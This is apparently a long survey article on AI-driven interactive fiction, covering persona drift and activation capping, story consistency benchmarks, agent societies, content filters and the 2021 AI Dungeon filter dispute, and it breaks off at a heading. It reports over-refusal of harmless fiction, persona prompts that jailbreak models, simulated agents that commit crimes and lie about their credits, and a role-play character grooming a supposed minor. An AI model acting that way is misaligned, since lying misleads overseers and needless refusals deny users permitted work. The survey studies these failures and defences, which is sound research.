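Lu and colleagues set the minimum at roughly the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested capping with prompts that instruct a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across their three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

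Ding and colleagues had less success with the same axis when they pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant by adding to its activations at one layer. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers became no more assistant-like. This doesn't refute capping, since Lu and colleagues found that they had to intervene at several layers at once. But an operator shouldn't treat a position near the assistant end of the axis as proof that the text is fine.

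### Whether a stable assistant can play a villain

Lu and colleagues used four tests to check for lost abilities. None of them involves playing a role, and there are reasons to expect that capping makes models worse at it. When they pushed models away from the assistant, the models took on roles more fully. Qwen, told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Capping works in the other direction. The capped Qwen would still play the insider-trading broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. This is useful when an assistant is under attack, but a crime drama needs the character to remain a criminal. The anchor has the same problem in a cruder form, because reminding a model that it is an AI assistant while it plays an innkeeper largely breaks the character.

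The assistant's habits can limit a role even without any such remedy. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through, turned their characters into personas, and had six models continue the stories. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, it also had the model choose without the persona, using only the character's name, location and factual memories. Another model labelled each action by how hard the character pushed. The lowest label meant giving way, and the highest meant using force, threats, theft or deception.

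In interviews during the stories, the characters stayed close to their personas. Scores averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median drift was zero with every model. But the persona changed how hard the character pushed in fewer than one choice in five. In about three out of four choices, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. In one choice in six, the persona called for pressing on but the character held back, as the model would have done without the persona. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often, the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited.

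A polite villain may therefore have been too cautious from the first scene, rather than having drifted. If so, a reminder that restores his opening behaviour would restore the caution too. The models could still portray wrongdoing, since with five of the six, characters whose personas called for crossing a line did so about four times in five. But Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which models played less moral characters less faithfully.

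Reminders and consistency training avoid this trade-off because they can hold a model to whatever character the author chose. Capping might avoid it too if the minimum came from the villain's usual activations instead of the assistant's, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that. They did find that the further a model's first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model went on to answer a harmful question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. An operator who wants a frightening demon has to allow that distance and find another way to stop it from giving players real instructions for a ransomware attack.

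## How long stories and simulated worlds lose consistency

Facts can drift in a long run just as a character's manner can. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a 100,000-word story by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The model worked from a summary of the story so far, which it rewrote after every chapter. By chapter 36 the summary listed her birth year as "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963.

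The model made a small mistake, then added a day and a month to it as if it were fact. This can happen whenever a model's output becomes part of its next input, because the input presents the author's facts and the model's own errors as the same kind of text, and the model builds on both. Repetition grows in the same way, because a phrase that has already appeared three times becomes more likely to appear again.

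A run can also fail without contradicting itself. It can become repetitive, as when Klaus ate lunch three times in Smallville. Its plot can stall, so that little happens, or it can converge on a few themes the model tends to produce, wherever it started. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others. A story in which two characters sip tea for a hundred turns would pass any check for contradictions. Ma and colleagues' longest stories passed such a check but left out events the author required.

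### Counting contradictions

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looks for 19 types of error and must quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 made the fewest errors, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52 per 10,000 words and MiniMax-M1 made 3.45. These models all date from 2025. Most errors involved the timeline or factual details such as names, appearances and quantities.

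When a story contradicts itself, the original fact usually appears in the first quarter and the contradiction before or around the middle. The average gap between them is about 30% of the story's length for dates and geography, but under 5% for slips in point of view, so a better long-term memory would do little to prevent those slips.

Errors also tend to occur where the model is less certain. In two small Qwen models, entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest checking the text whenever entropy rises, but with a difference this small, many checks would probably find no error.

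The checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found even fewer, 171, which suggests that ordinary readers overlook most contradictions too.

In these stories, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. Wan and Chen had to change the method to test whether this holds for whole novels. A judge that reads 100,000 words lists only some of the contradictions, which makes long stories look better than they are. Their judge checks against the entire story, but for nearly all types of error it counts only those that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words.

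They compared two kinds of memory. One is the rewritten summary that changed Dr. Vale's age. The other, NstAgent, keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and lets the model search or reread earlier chapters. Both write from the same fixed outline. The table gives the contradictions reported per 10,000 words:

| Model and memory | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
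|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With summaries, most of the increase in errors per word comes before 20,000 words. Part of this increase is probably an artefact, because opening pages, where there is little to contradict, make up more of the shortest stories. Beyond 20,000 words the rate is nearly flat, so a story five times as long has about five times as many errors. This is slower growth than the feedback loop might lead us to expect. The outline probably helps, because it stays the same for every chapter, but an interactive story has no such outline unless someone writes one.

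These rates are also many times higher than Li and colleagues', and the judge seems to be the main reason. DOME, an older story-writing program, averaged 1.0 in Li and colleagues' tests and between 6.9 and 9.6 on the matching measure in Wan and Chen's, though the underlying models differed. Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all 120 contradictions they planted, but it also reported the expected type of contradiction in 6 of 24 passages that contained none. The differences between methods are therefore more reliable than the rates.

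### Generated video worlds

A video world model generates a scene that a player can explore. It typically produces each new frame from earlier frames and the player's latest input. Unless the designers add a map, the only record of a castle tower that has left the screen is in the earlier frames the model can still use.

Small visual errors accumulate because each frame becomes input for later ones. As a rough model, suppose each frame keeps a share $\lambda$ of the previous frame's error and adds a new error $\varepsilon$:

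$$e_t=\lambda e_{t-1}+\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the error levels off at 10. If $\lambda=1.1$, it passes 1,000 within 50 frames, or about two seconds of video. Making each frame slightly better lowers $\varepsilon$, but getting $\lambda$ below 1 matters much more over a long run. Ordinary training is poor at keeping $\lambda$ low, because the model learns to continue real footage but during generation it has to continue its own imperfect frames.

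A chapter on video world models in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this compounding error from insufficient memory. A model with too little memory may show a different castle when the player looks back, even though the picture is still sharp. Compounding error can smear the picture even if the castle stays in place.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its world model Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, can do so for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). That is enough time to look around a castle, but too little to leave on a quest and return. Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Genie 4*, that Gemini models supply reasoning to help keep the simulation coherent. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Google's Genie 4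 creates worlds you can walk through* that Google still acknowledges drift in objects and visual details. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access in November, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*.

A survey, *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), describes several ways to extend that time. Developers can train the model on noisy frames so that it learns to recover from errors. They can also give it a memory of selected earlier views, or reconstruct the scene in 3D so that the tower has a fixed position. *LIVE* (2026) uses a training method called cycle consistency, in which the model generates forward from real frames and then works back to them. Accumulated errors show up as a mismatch with the real frames, which training reduces.

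In *StableWorld*, Yang et al. (2026) instead change which frames the model receives. They found that errors build up within a single scene even when the player hardly does anything. Their program discards recent frames that show nearly the same view as an earlier, cleaner one. This made three open systems, Matrix-Game, Open-Oasis and Hunyuan-GameCraft, more stable.

A video world is easier to keep consistent when nothing in it moves. *WorldMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory in video worlds, cites a finding that models with strong spatial consistency tend to keep scenes static, so it tests separately whether events continue while the player looks away.

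### Models that talk to each other

When two language models talk with no human involved, no new material enters the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines where such conversations end up. An attractor here is a stable way of behaving that a model's conversations settle into whatever the topic. Models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker assigned to each side. Each debate paired either two copies of the same model or two different models.

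To detect attractors, the researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. They compared the final replies from debates between copies of the same model. Each model's score was the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final replies. They took a score above 1 as evidence that a model had a region of its own. All eight models in this comparison scored between 1.50 and 4.08.

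But no model could have failed this test. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the average squared distances of two models' endings from their own centres, and let $D$ be the distance between those centres. The score for model $A$ then works out as

$$\frac{W_A+W_B+D^2}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B+D^2}{W_A}$$

which is always above 1 if the endings vary at all. Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

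The case for attractors therefore depends on the paper's other results. Conversations with the same opening diverged over time depending on which model was speaking. This still happened when the researchers removed the assigned sides, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions. The models also had recognisable habits. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and its partners began to do the same.

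The paper doesn't count how many conversations reached an attractor, but it cites a figure from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Each copy may have answered the other's warmth with slightly more of its own.

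Pairing different models doesn't prevent convergence either. Two different models that talked to each other ended up on average 24% closer together than when each talked to its own copy. The effect ranged from 68% closer for two small OpenAI models to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. If an author casts a different model in each role, the models may still start to sound alike.

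### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Societies of agents add memory, places and consequences to these conversations. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models. The towns had more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live weather and news from New York. Each agent had a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. Agents could propose and vote on laws at the town hall, and could die if they ran out of energy.

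The software enforced some limits, such as allowing agents to vote only at the town hall. But the rules against theft, violence and arson existed only as text, and the tools for committing these crimes worked.

| Town | Alive on day 15 | Government | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate activity | Rose throughout |
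| Mixed | 3 | Most votes, barely half in favour | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A few proposals | Rose rapidly until everyone died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | Few |

The agents in the Grok town committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town acted but never coordinated. The Claude town was orderly, but its agents agreed to almost everything. They also told 18 lies that the researchers could verify, nearly all of them claims to have run out of credits when the ledger showed otherwise.

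Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini town as a "shared hallucination" because its agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the state of the world. Something similar happened in the mixed town, where agents passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The surviving agents then spent several days preparing for the arrival, writing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to Lux. Each document gave them more to build on in the next, though the list of residents contradicted them all.

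The towns diverged within the first week, and by then their outcomes were largely set. Agents' behaviour also depended on which other models shared their town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad outcome each time, but they published figures from one run per town. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best, so the table is a poor guide to which company's models would govern well.

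Some projects have run much longer. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, follows the AI Village, where agents have spent about a year pursuing shared goals with memory files, their own computers and a group chat. The account is an observer's, not a controlled comparison, so it can't show which part of the set-up causes a given failure.

### What each remedy fixes and what it can worsen

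**Summaries** prevent a long history from overflowing the context window. They may also reduce repetition, because they drop the exact phrases that a model tends to copy, although Wan and Chen did not measure this. But they also lead to more contradictions. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3. Later summaries changed the singing to humming and added that the stone had never sung for the hero, so in chapter 8 it sings "for the first time". The summary was only 2,644 words by then, so Wan and Chen blame repeated paraphrasing rather than a lack of space.

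Giving a model the full history doesn't reliably keep it consistent. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put agents through a long series of social situations and found that their consistency declined when the whole history served as memory. A more selective memory improved it considerably.

**Retrieval** brings back the original wording, which helps most with details and dates. When Wan and Chen removed the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters, contradictions in DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories rose from 8.4 to 9.8 per 10,000 words. But the model has to start the retrieval itself, and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did. Retrieval can also make repetition worse, because it tends to return passages that resemble the current scene. In Smallville, retrieving a memory also reset its recency score, which made the agent more likely to retrieve it again.

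**An explicit world state** is the most direct way to guard against contradictions, and it can help with a stalled plot if it lists unresolved plot threads. Without NstAgent's record, the rate of abandoned plot threads rose from 0.53 to 0.84. With the record, Dr. Vale's birth year stayed the same once she had stated it. But a record also preserves mistakes. In another story, Luna called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane in chapter 4. The record then stored Haldane, and every later chapter that mentioned him used that name. That story had 15 reported contradictions, compared with 6 for the version with summaries.

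The record's weak point is that a language model writes it. *World Agent* (2026), which tests whether models can keep a simulated world running, found that scores fell as researchers removed pre-built structure. No model could reliably predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead. Code with precondition checks is a safer way to update any fact that an author can define beforehand. Agents also have to consult the record, and those preparing to welcome Lux apparently did not do so.

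**Periodic resets** remove accumulated damage by returning to a cleaner starting point, as Yang et al. do with video frames. Resets can also erase legitimate changes. If a player has smashed a vase, the cleaner frame may show it intact. A text service could restart the conversation with only the persona and the world state, which would clear repeated phrases and a mood that had built up over many turns. Restarting probably wouldn't stop the conversation from returning to an attractor, though, since fresh conversations between the same models ended up in similar states.

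**Outside events** address failures that memory doesn't: repetition, a stalled plot and convergence on a few themes. A storm or a stranger's arrival gives the characters something they didn't generate themselves. The evidence that this works is thin. All five towns in Emergence World received the same weather and news, and two still died out. Akkil and colleagues could have switched these signals off but report no comparison without them, so how much they helped is unknown. Each event also adds facts that later passages must stay consistent with, which makes contradictions more likely unless the software records them.

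## Content filters and the AI Dungeon dispute

A memory system can keep a story free of contradictions, but operators rely on content filters to catch material they have banned. The best-known dispute over such a filter in interactive fiction concerns AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model narrates freely. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, added a filter to stop sexual content involving children. Few players objected to the ban itself, but the filter also blocked harmless stories, and staff read private stories that it flagged.

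### Where a filter can sit

An operator can check text at three points:

| What the filter checks | What it can catch | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| Player input | A forbidden request, before the model answers it | The player can't make a harmless move |
| Model output | Forbidden text, whoever prompted it | The player waits for another reply or gets an error message |
| Stored stories | Material that earlier checks missed | An innocent player may come under suspicion |

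A model can add forbidden material after an innocent sentence from the player, so checking only the player's input will miss that material. Checks on stored stories matter most when a player publishes one, because other people will then read it.

Many filters give each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a text fails. A stricter threshold catches more forbidden material but also more acceptable material. Language models also refuse some requests because of their training. These refusals work much like a built-in filter, but a game's developer usually has no threshold to adjust.

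When a text fails, the software can respond in several ways:

- **Block** it, by rejecting the player's sentence or withholding the model's reply.
- **Replace** it with something safe, such as a prewritten line that ends the scene.
- **Resample**, by having the model write another reply and checking that one.
- **Flag** it to a person, who may read more of the story and decide whether to act against the player.

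### Depicting, condemning and inviting

The sentence "He hit her again" could come from a novel that condemns domestic violence, a witness's statement in a detective story, or a romance that treats the violence as proof of love. A filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish between these uses.

AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines*, which cover published material, depend on this distinction. Stories about domestic abuse can be rated Mature if they don't romanticise it, but content that glorifies abuse goes in Unrated, the adults-only category. The rules against hate speech don't apply to dwarves who loathe elves. Some other rules are much cruder, though easy to apply consistently. For example, any mention of a succubus makes a story at least Mature, even if it appears in a lecture on folklore.

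A filter can classify a sentence more accurately if it also checks the surrounding story. However, a passage it misclassifies stays in the text it checks and may cause false positives for many turns.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable turns, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong block in a 300-turn session is

$$1-0.995^{300}\approx0.78$$

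A filter that allows 99.5% of acceptable turns would still interrupt about 78% of long sessions. If the errors came in runs of ten, the same error rate would affect only about 14% of those sessions, but each affected player would be blocked for ten turns in a row.

Resampling nearly eliminates errors that depend on the wording of a particular reply. If the model drafts three replies, and the filter wrongly rejects each with an independent probability of 0.5%, all three fail with probability

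$$0.005^3=0.000000125$$

That is one turn in eight million, or about one 300-turn session in 27,000. But the drafts all continue the same story, so if an earlier phrase triggers the filter, or every reply has to repeat it, all three drafts fail. If a fifth of the errors are of this kind, they affect 0.1% of turns, and the share of sessions with at least one wrong block is about $1-0.999^{300}\approx0.26$, however many drafts the model writes.

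Resampling can also let more forbidden text through. Imagine a scene in which 90% of the model's possible replies contain forbidden material, and a filter that passes every acceptable reply but misses a tenth of the forbidden ones. With a single draft, forbidden text reaches the player 9% of the time. If the software instead tries up to three drafts and shows the first that passes, the chance is

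$$0.09\times(1+0.81+0.81^2)\approx0.22$$

where 0.81 is the chance that a draft is forbidden and the filter catches it. A reply that passes after several others have failed therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes first time. In such a scene, a prewritten line would be safer than another draft.

When offences are rare, most of a filter's flags can be mistakes even if it seldom misjudges a turn, which is a problem for operators who punish players. Suppose one turn in 1,000 contains forbidden material, and the filter catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 0.5% of all other turns. In 100,000 turns, it would flag 90 correctly and about 500 wrongly, so roughly 85% of its flags would be mistakes. That may be tolerable if each mistake delays the player by a few seconds, but not if each one leads to a ban. These rates are hypothetical, because Latitude has not published the error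 rates of its 2021 filter.

### From a student project to GPT-3

Nick Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a student hackathon in 2019, using OpenAI's GPT-2. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a version released that December replaced menus of generated choices with free text and attracted 100,000 players within a week. Walton had further trained its model on stories scraped from ChooseYourStory, a digital gamebook site. The game kept no world state, and later tools for pinning facts mostly added more text to each request, so Latitude had no rules to adjust when it wanted to exclude content.

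In mid-2020 Latitude gave paying players access to Dragon, a model based on GPT-3 that was far more coherent than its predecessor. In his announcement, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton looked forward to games that would not limit players to options a developer had written. He also mentioned that Latitude had trained the model on AI Dungeon data, which later became part of the dispute.

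In February 2021, before the filter arrived, Walton told Utah Business that programmers build a traditional game from nothing, whereas an AI game starts with everything possible and its developers have to add constraints. A "safe mode" was on by default. Walton said Latitude was working to reduce unwanted sexual content, but that it wanted to help players avoid what they disliked and did not intend to police their stories.

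### The filter of April 2021

Accounts differ on how the issue came up. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it approached OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* instead says that a new monitoring system brought the issue to light and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Some players were producing the material deliberately, but others reported that the model introduced sexual content unprompted.

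OpenAI then prohibited such content in its policy. According to AI Dungeon, Latitude could either build its own filter in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude, which had no other supplier of language models and feared being shut down, chose to build its own filter.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without announcing it. Utah Business reports that players started seeing the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and speculating about censorship. Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day.

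By then players were collecting examples of harmless text that the filter had flagged. The best known is a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot reports both this example and a question about a British boy in a green jacket. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after the player used a swear word. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter blocked any mention of her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that these flags were mistakes.

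These examples suggest that the filter reacted to words associated with children regardless of what the scene was about. Players also posted examples of forbidden material that it had missed. A stricter threshold would have reduced the misses only by blocking more harmless text.

### Staff reviews and private stories

Latitude's blog post said that staff reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Latitude later told players that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might look through the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use if it looked right. Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. But staff had to read a flagged passage to find out whether it broke the rules, so each false positive that went to review exposed innocent private writing.

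The first version of the system also banned players automatically, and Latitude has since admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Players could lose their accounts over text they hadn't written. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for additional training. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data.

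A security flaw made the privacy concerns worse. A researcher had found a way to read unpublished stories in bulk, at about 1,000 requests per minute, and accessed the data between 15 and 19 April. According to Gizmodo Australia, the researcher said this was the second time they had found the flaw, and they published the details to pressure the developers. The researcher estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. Vice reported the findings in the same article that covered the filter. Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but took nearly six months to send players an official notice. No passwords or email addresses were taken.

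The game's rating on the Google Play Store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter's launch. Some of that drop came from players who organised to lower the rating in protest. Others cancelled their subscriptions or looked for alternatives. Within a few days, more than 6,000 people joined the chat server of NovelAI, a planned competitor that used an open model outside OpenAI's control.

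On 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at a company called Taskup, which worked for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. The contractor labelled text so that OpenAI could detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but that information never became public.

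AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* acknowledges that many people confuse the Taskup leak with the security flaw. The difference matters to filter designers because better security could have prevented the researcher's access, but the leak came from building a filter. Real text helps developers train and test a filter, and everyone who labels that text can read and copy it.

### The August agreement

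In August 2021 Latitude ended its manual review of private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. According to the announcement, quoted by Techdirt, requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Latitude's narrower content policy still applied. The change reduced wrong flags and suspensions, but responses from Latitude's models were slower.

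This agreement made filtering mistakes less disruptive as well as less frequent. If OpenAI's filter flagged a sword fight, the player could continue with a slower model. An operator can do this only if it has a second model, which Latitude had lacked a few months earlier.

### An agreed prohibition and disputed means

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the prohibition in a statement, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." Latitude agreed with the prohibition and kept it in its own policies, but objected to the short deadline and the breadth of OpenAI's filter. It later apologised for its own rushed work, wrongful bans and poor communication. Latitude also says that OpenAI, its former supplier, required the manual reviews, and that OpenAI's requirement to approve public statements about the Taskup leak delayed the announcement. OpenAI's account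 of these details isn't public.

Players disagreed, but those who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate. One player wrote in the game's chat server that a ban on underage content "might be perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but feared that Latitude would gradually extend it. Others objected to strangers reading private fantasies they had written about adults. One of them had come to AI Dungeon from Replika, a companion chatbot, for the same kind of privacy.

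The ban was meant to prevent child sexual abuse material, but one of the critics was a player who had experienced child sexual assault. This player used the game as therapy because it let them pause or rewrite a scene at any point. They told Vice that the changes didn't seem designed to protect victims like them, and compared the reviews to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Such a player might well write about abuse to condemn it, and a crude filter is likely to wrongly flag that kind of text.

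The three sides largely agreed about what the game should never produce. They disagreed about whether an automated flag justified a ban, who could read a private story, and whether players should have been told about the system before it launched. An operator could keep the same prohibition and answer all of these questions differently, as Latitude eventually did.

### Private play without reviewers

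Latitude's current policy, set out in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, is never to moderate unpublished single-player stories, so private play can't lead to a flag, suspension or ban. A filter still blocks model output that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, but no person reviews those cases. The software generates several possible replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. If none passes, the player sees a message with an explanation and suggested ways to continue.

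Players can also choose stricter limits. AI Dungeon now sends the model's output to an outside company, Hive, for a safety score. If the score doesn't meet the player's chosen level, the game offers another reply or reports a problem. The three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, correspond roughly to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. This system replaced the old safe mode, which had let through scenes that players found uncomfortable. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately and doesn't train on it.

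Published material gets more scrutiny. An automatic checker rates each scenario before publication, and its author can ask a person to review the rating. But the rating doesn't control what happens during play, so a scenario rated for everyone can still lead to a violent adventure unless the player's safety setting prevents it.

AI Dungeon's staff read private inputs only with a player's permission or when a player submits them as feedback. This policy removes the main complaint of 2021 but makes the filter's mistakes harder to measure. Players will complain when the filter wrongly blocks them, but a player who wanted forbidden text has no reason to report that the filter missed it. Latitude says players now rarely have problems with its filters, but it publishes no figures.

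A game that depends on OpenAI's models can't safely promise that private play will never have consequences. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company's prohibition on such exploitation covers fictional stories and role-play. OpenAI's staff review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. When OpenAI finds a developer's users attempting to produce prohibited material, it notifies the developer and expects the developer to ban them. A developer that repeatedly fails to act can lose its own access.

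OpenAI says it is illegal in the United States to test models with child sexual abuse material, even if simulated. This makes it harder for developers to find out how often their safeguards fail.

### Wrongful refusals since 2025

Newer models still refuse harmless fiction. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that work with images, includes two requests to Meta's Llama 3.2 for a five-sentence story about two people in a photograph. The model refused to write about a doctor and a nurse on the grounds that the content was sexually explicit. It also refused to write about a person skilled in maths and one who wasn't, and suggested seeking help for suicidal thoughts. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such refusals happen.

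Writers report similar experiences. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes a 2025 study in which Lan Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally said the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. But fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes got different results. One user became so wary of triggering warnings that they stopped using the tool. People are more likely to post about a filter that annoys them than one that works, so the posts can't provide an error rate either.

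The errors have continued in 2026. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on tasks from the design of interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and rejected them again on repeated attempts. Some other refusals in the benchmark disappeared when the researchers tried again. Drawing more candidates can't fix the four persistent refusals, because every attempt uses the same prompt that triggers them.

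*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines real requests for stories from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. A prompt with no explicit content can still break another rule, so the 1.9% isn't a false positive rate. Some refusals of explicit prompts may also have been mistakes. Still, if most of the 1.9% were mistakes, a writer who made a few dozen requests would probably be wrongly refused at least once.

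### Missed harm in role-play

Filters also miss harmful requests that appear inside fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a moderation classifier of the same name and examines some of its mistakes. Several harmful prompts that the classifier labeled safe were long fictional narratives or role-play. These examples don't show how often this happens, but they show why an operator can't simply exempt anything that looks like a story.

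Some of GLiGuard's apparent misses were errors in the test data. One benchmark labelled the phrase "wipe out the competition" as harmful, and a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, the hobbit from *The Lord of the Rings*, was also labelled harmful. A filter that correctly allowed these prompts would be marked wrong. Developers who tune a filter to such a benchmark may teach it the same mistakes.

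A fair test of a content filter needs acceptable text as well as harmful text. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on safe and unsafe conversations based on real failures of AI applications. The tests of PANGeA's input checks left out acceptable text. A test for a story game should also include villains, battles and grief, because a filter that handles customer-service questions well may still fail on a murder mystery.

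*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared several kinds of filter and found that language models that followed detailed instructions and reasoned step by step were more robust but much slower. Among the simpler systems, one took 0.04 seconds per text and another took about a second. A one-second delay matters less in a text game than in a live stream, but checking three drafts one after another at that speed would take about three seconds.

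Gao and colleagues recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible, along with clearer explanations and a way to appeal. A warning before a gory battle lets the player decide whether to continue, and a mistaken warning wastes only a moment. But a warning can't enforce a ban on sexual content involving children, so the operator still has to block that text, and every false positive will stop a harmless story.

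## Role-play services, age limits and structured formats

On a role-play service, a language model plays a character whom the user treats as a friend, a partner or a film character. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes people who talk with one character for weeks or months. A filter that checks each message separately can approve them all and still miss how the whole conversation affects the user. Some operators have therefore changed the characters or limited who may talk to them and how.

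### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old tells a character about a quarrel with a friend, and the character replies, "I'm always here for you." No sensible rule would block that reply. But if the character repeats it every evening for two months, and hints each time that the friend will never understand, the teenager may stop seeing friends.

An operator could look for the pattern by keeping a running score. Say the score gains a point on each day that the character discourages the user from seeing other people, and loses a tenth of its value every night. After $n$ such days in a row it stands at

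$$\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}$$

One bad day gives a score of 1, which soon fades. If every day is bad, the score passes 5 on the seventh day, which would trigger an alarm set at 5.

Adding up the points is easier than defining what earns one, since a jealous lover in a tragedy might earn a point in every scene. The operator also has to analyse private conversations over weeks and store a judgement about each user. Character.AI, one of the largest role-play services, kept internal risk scores for users it had flagged. When the company went bankrupt, it proposed to sell those scores along with other data, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

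Blocking one message also leaves the rest of the conversation in the context window, and the model continues from there. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa recounts a test described in a court filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and talked to a character who claimed to be 21. After Character.AI filtered a message during a sexual exchange, the character continued the scene by suggesting they move to a private chat, although they were already in one.

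### Replika in 2023

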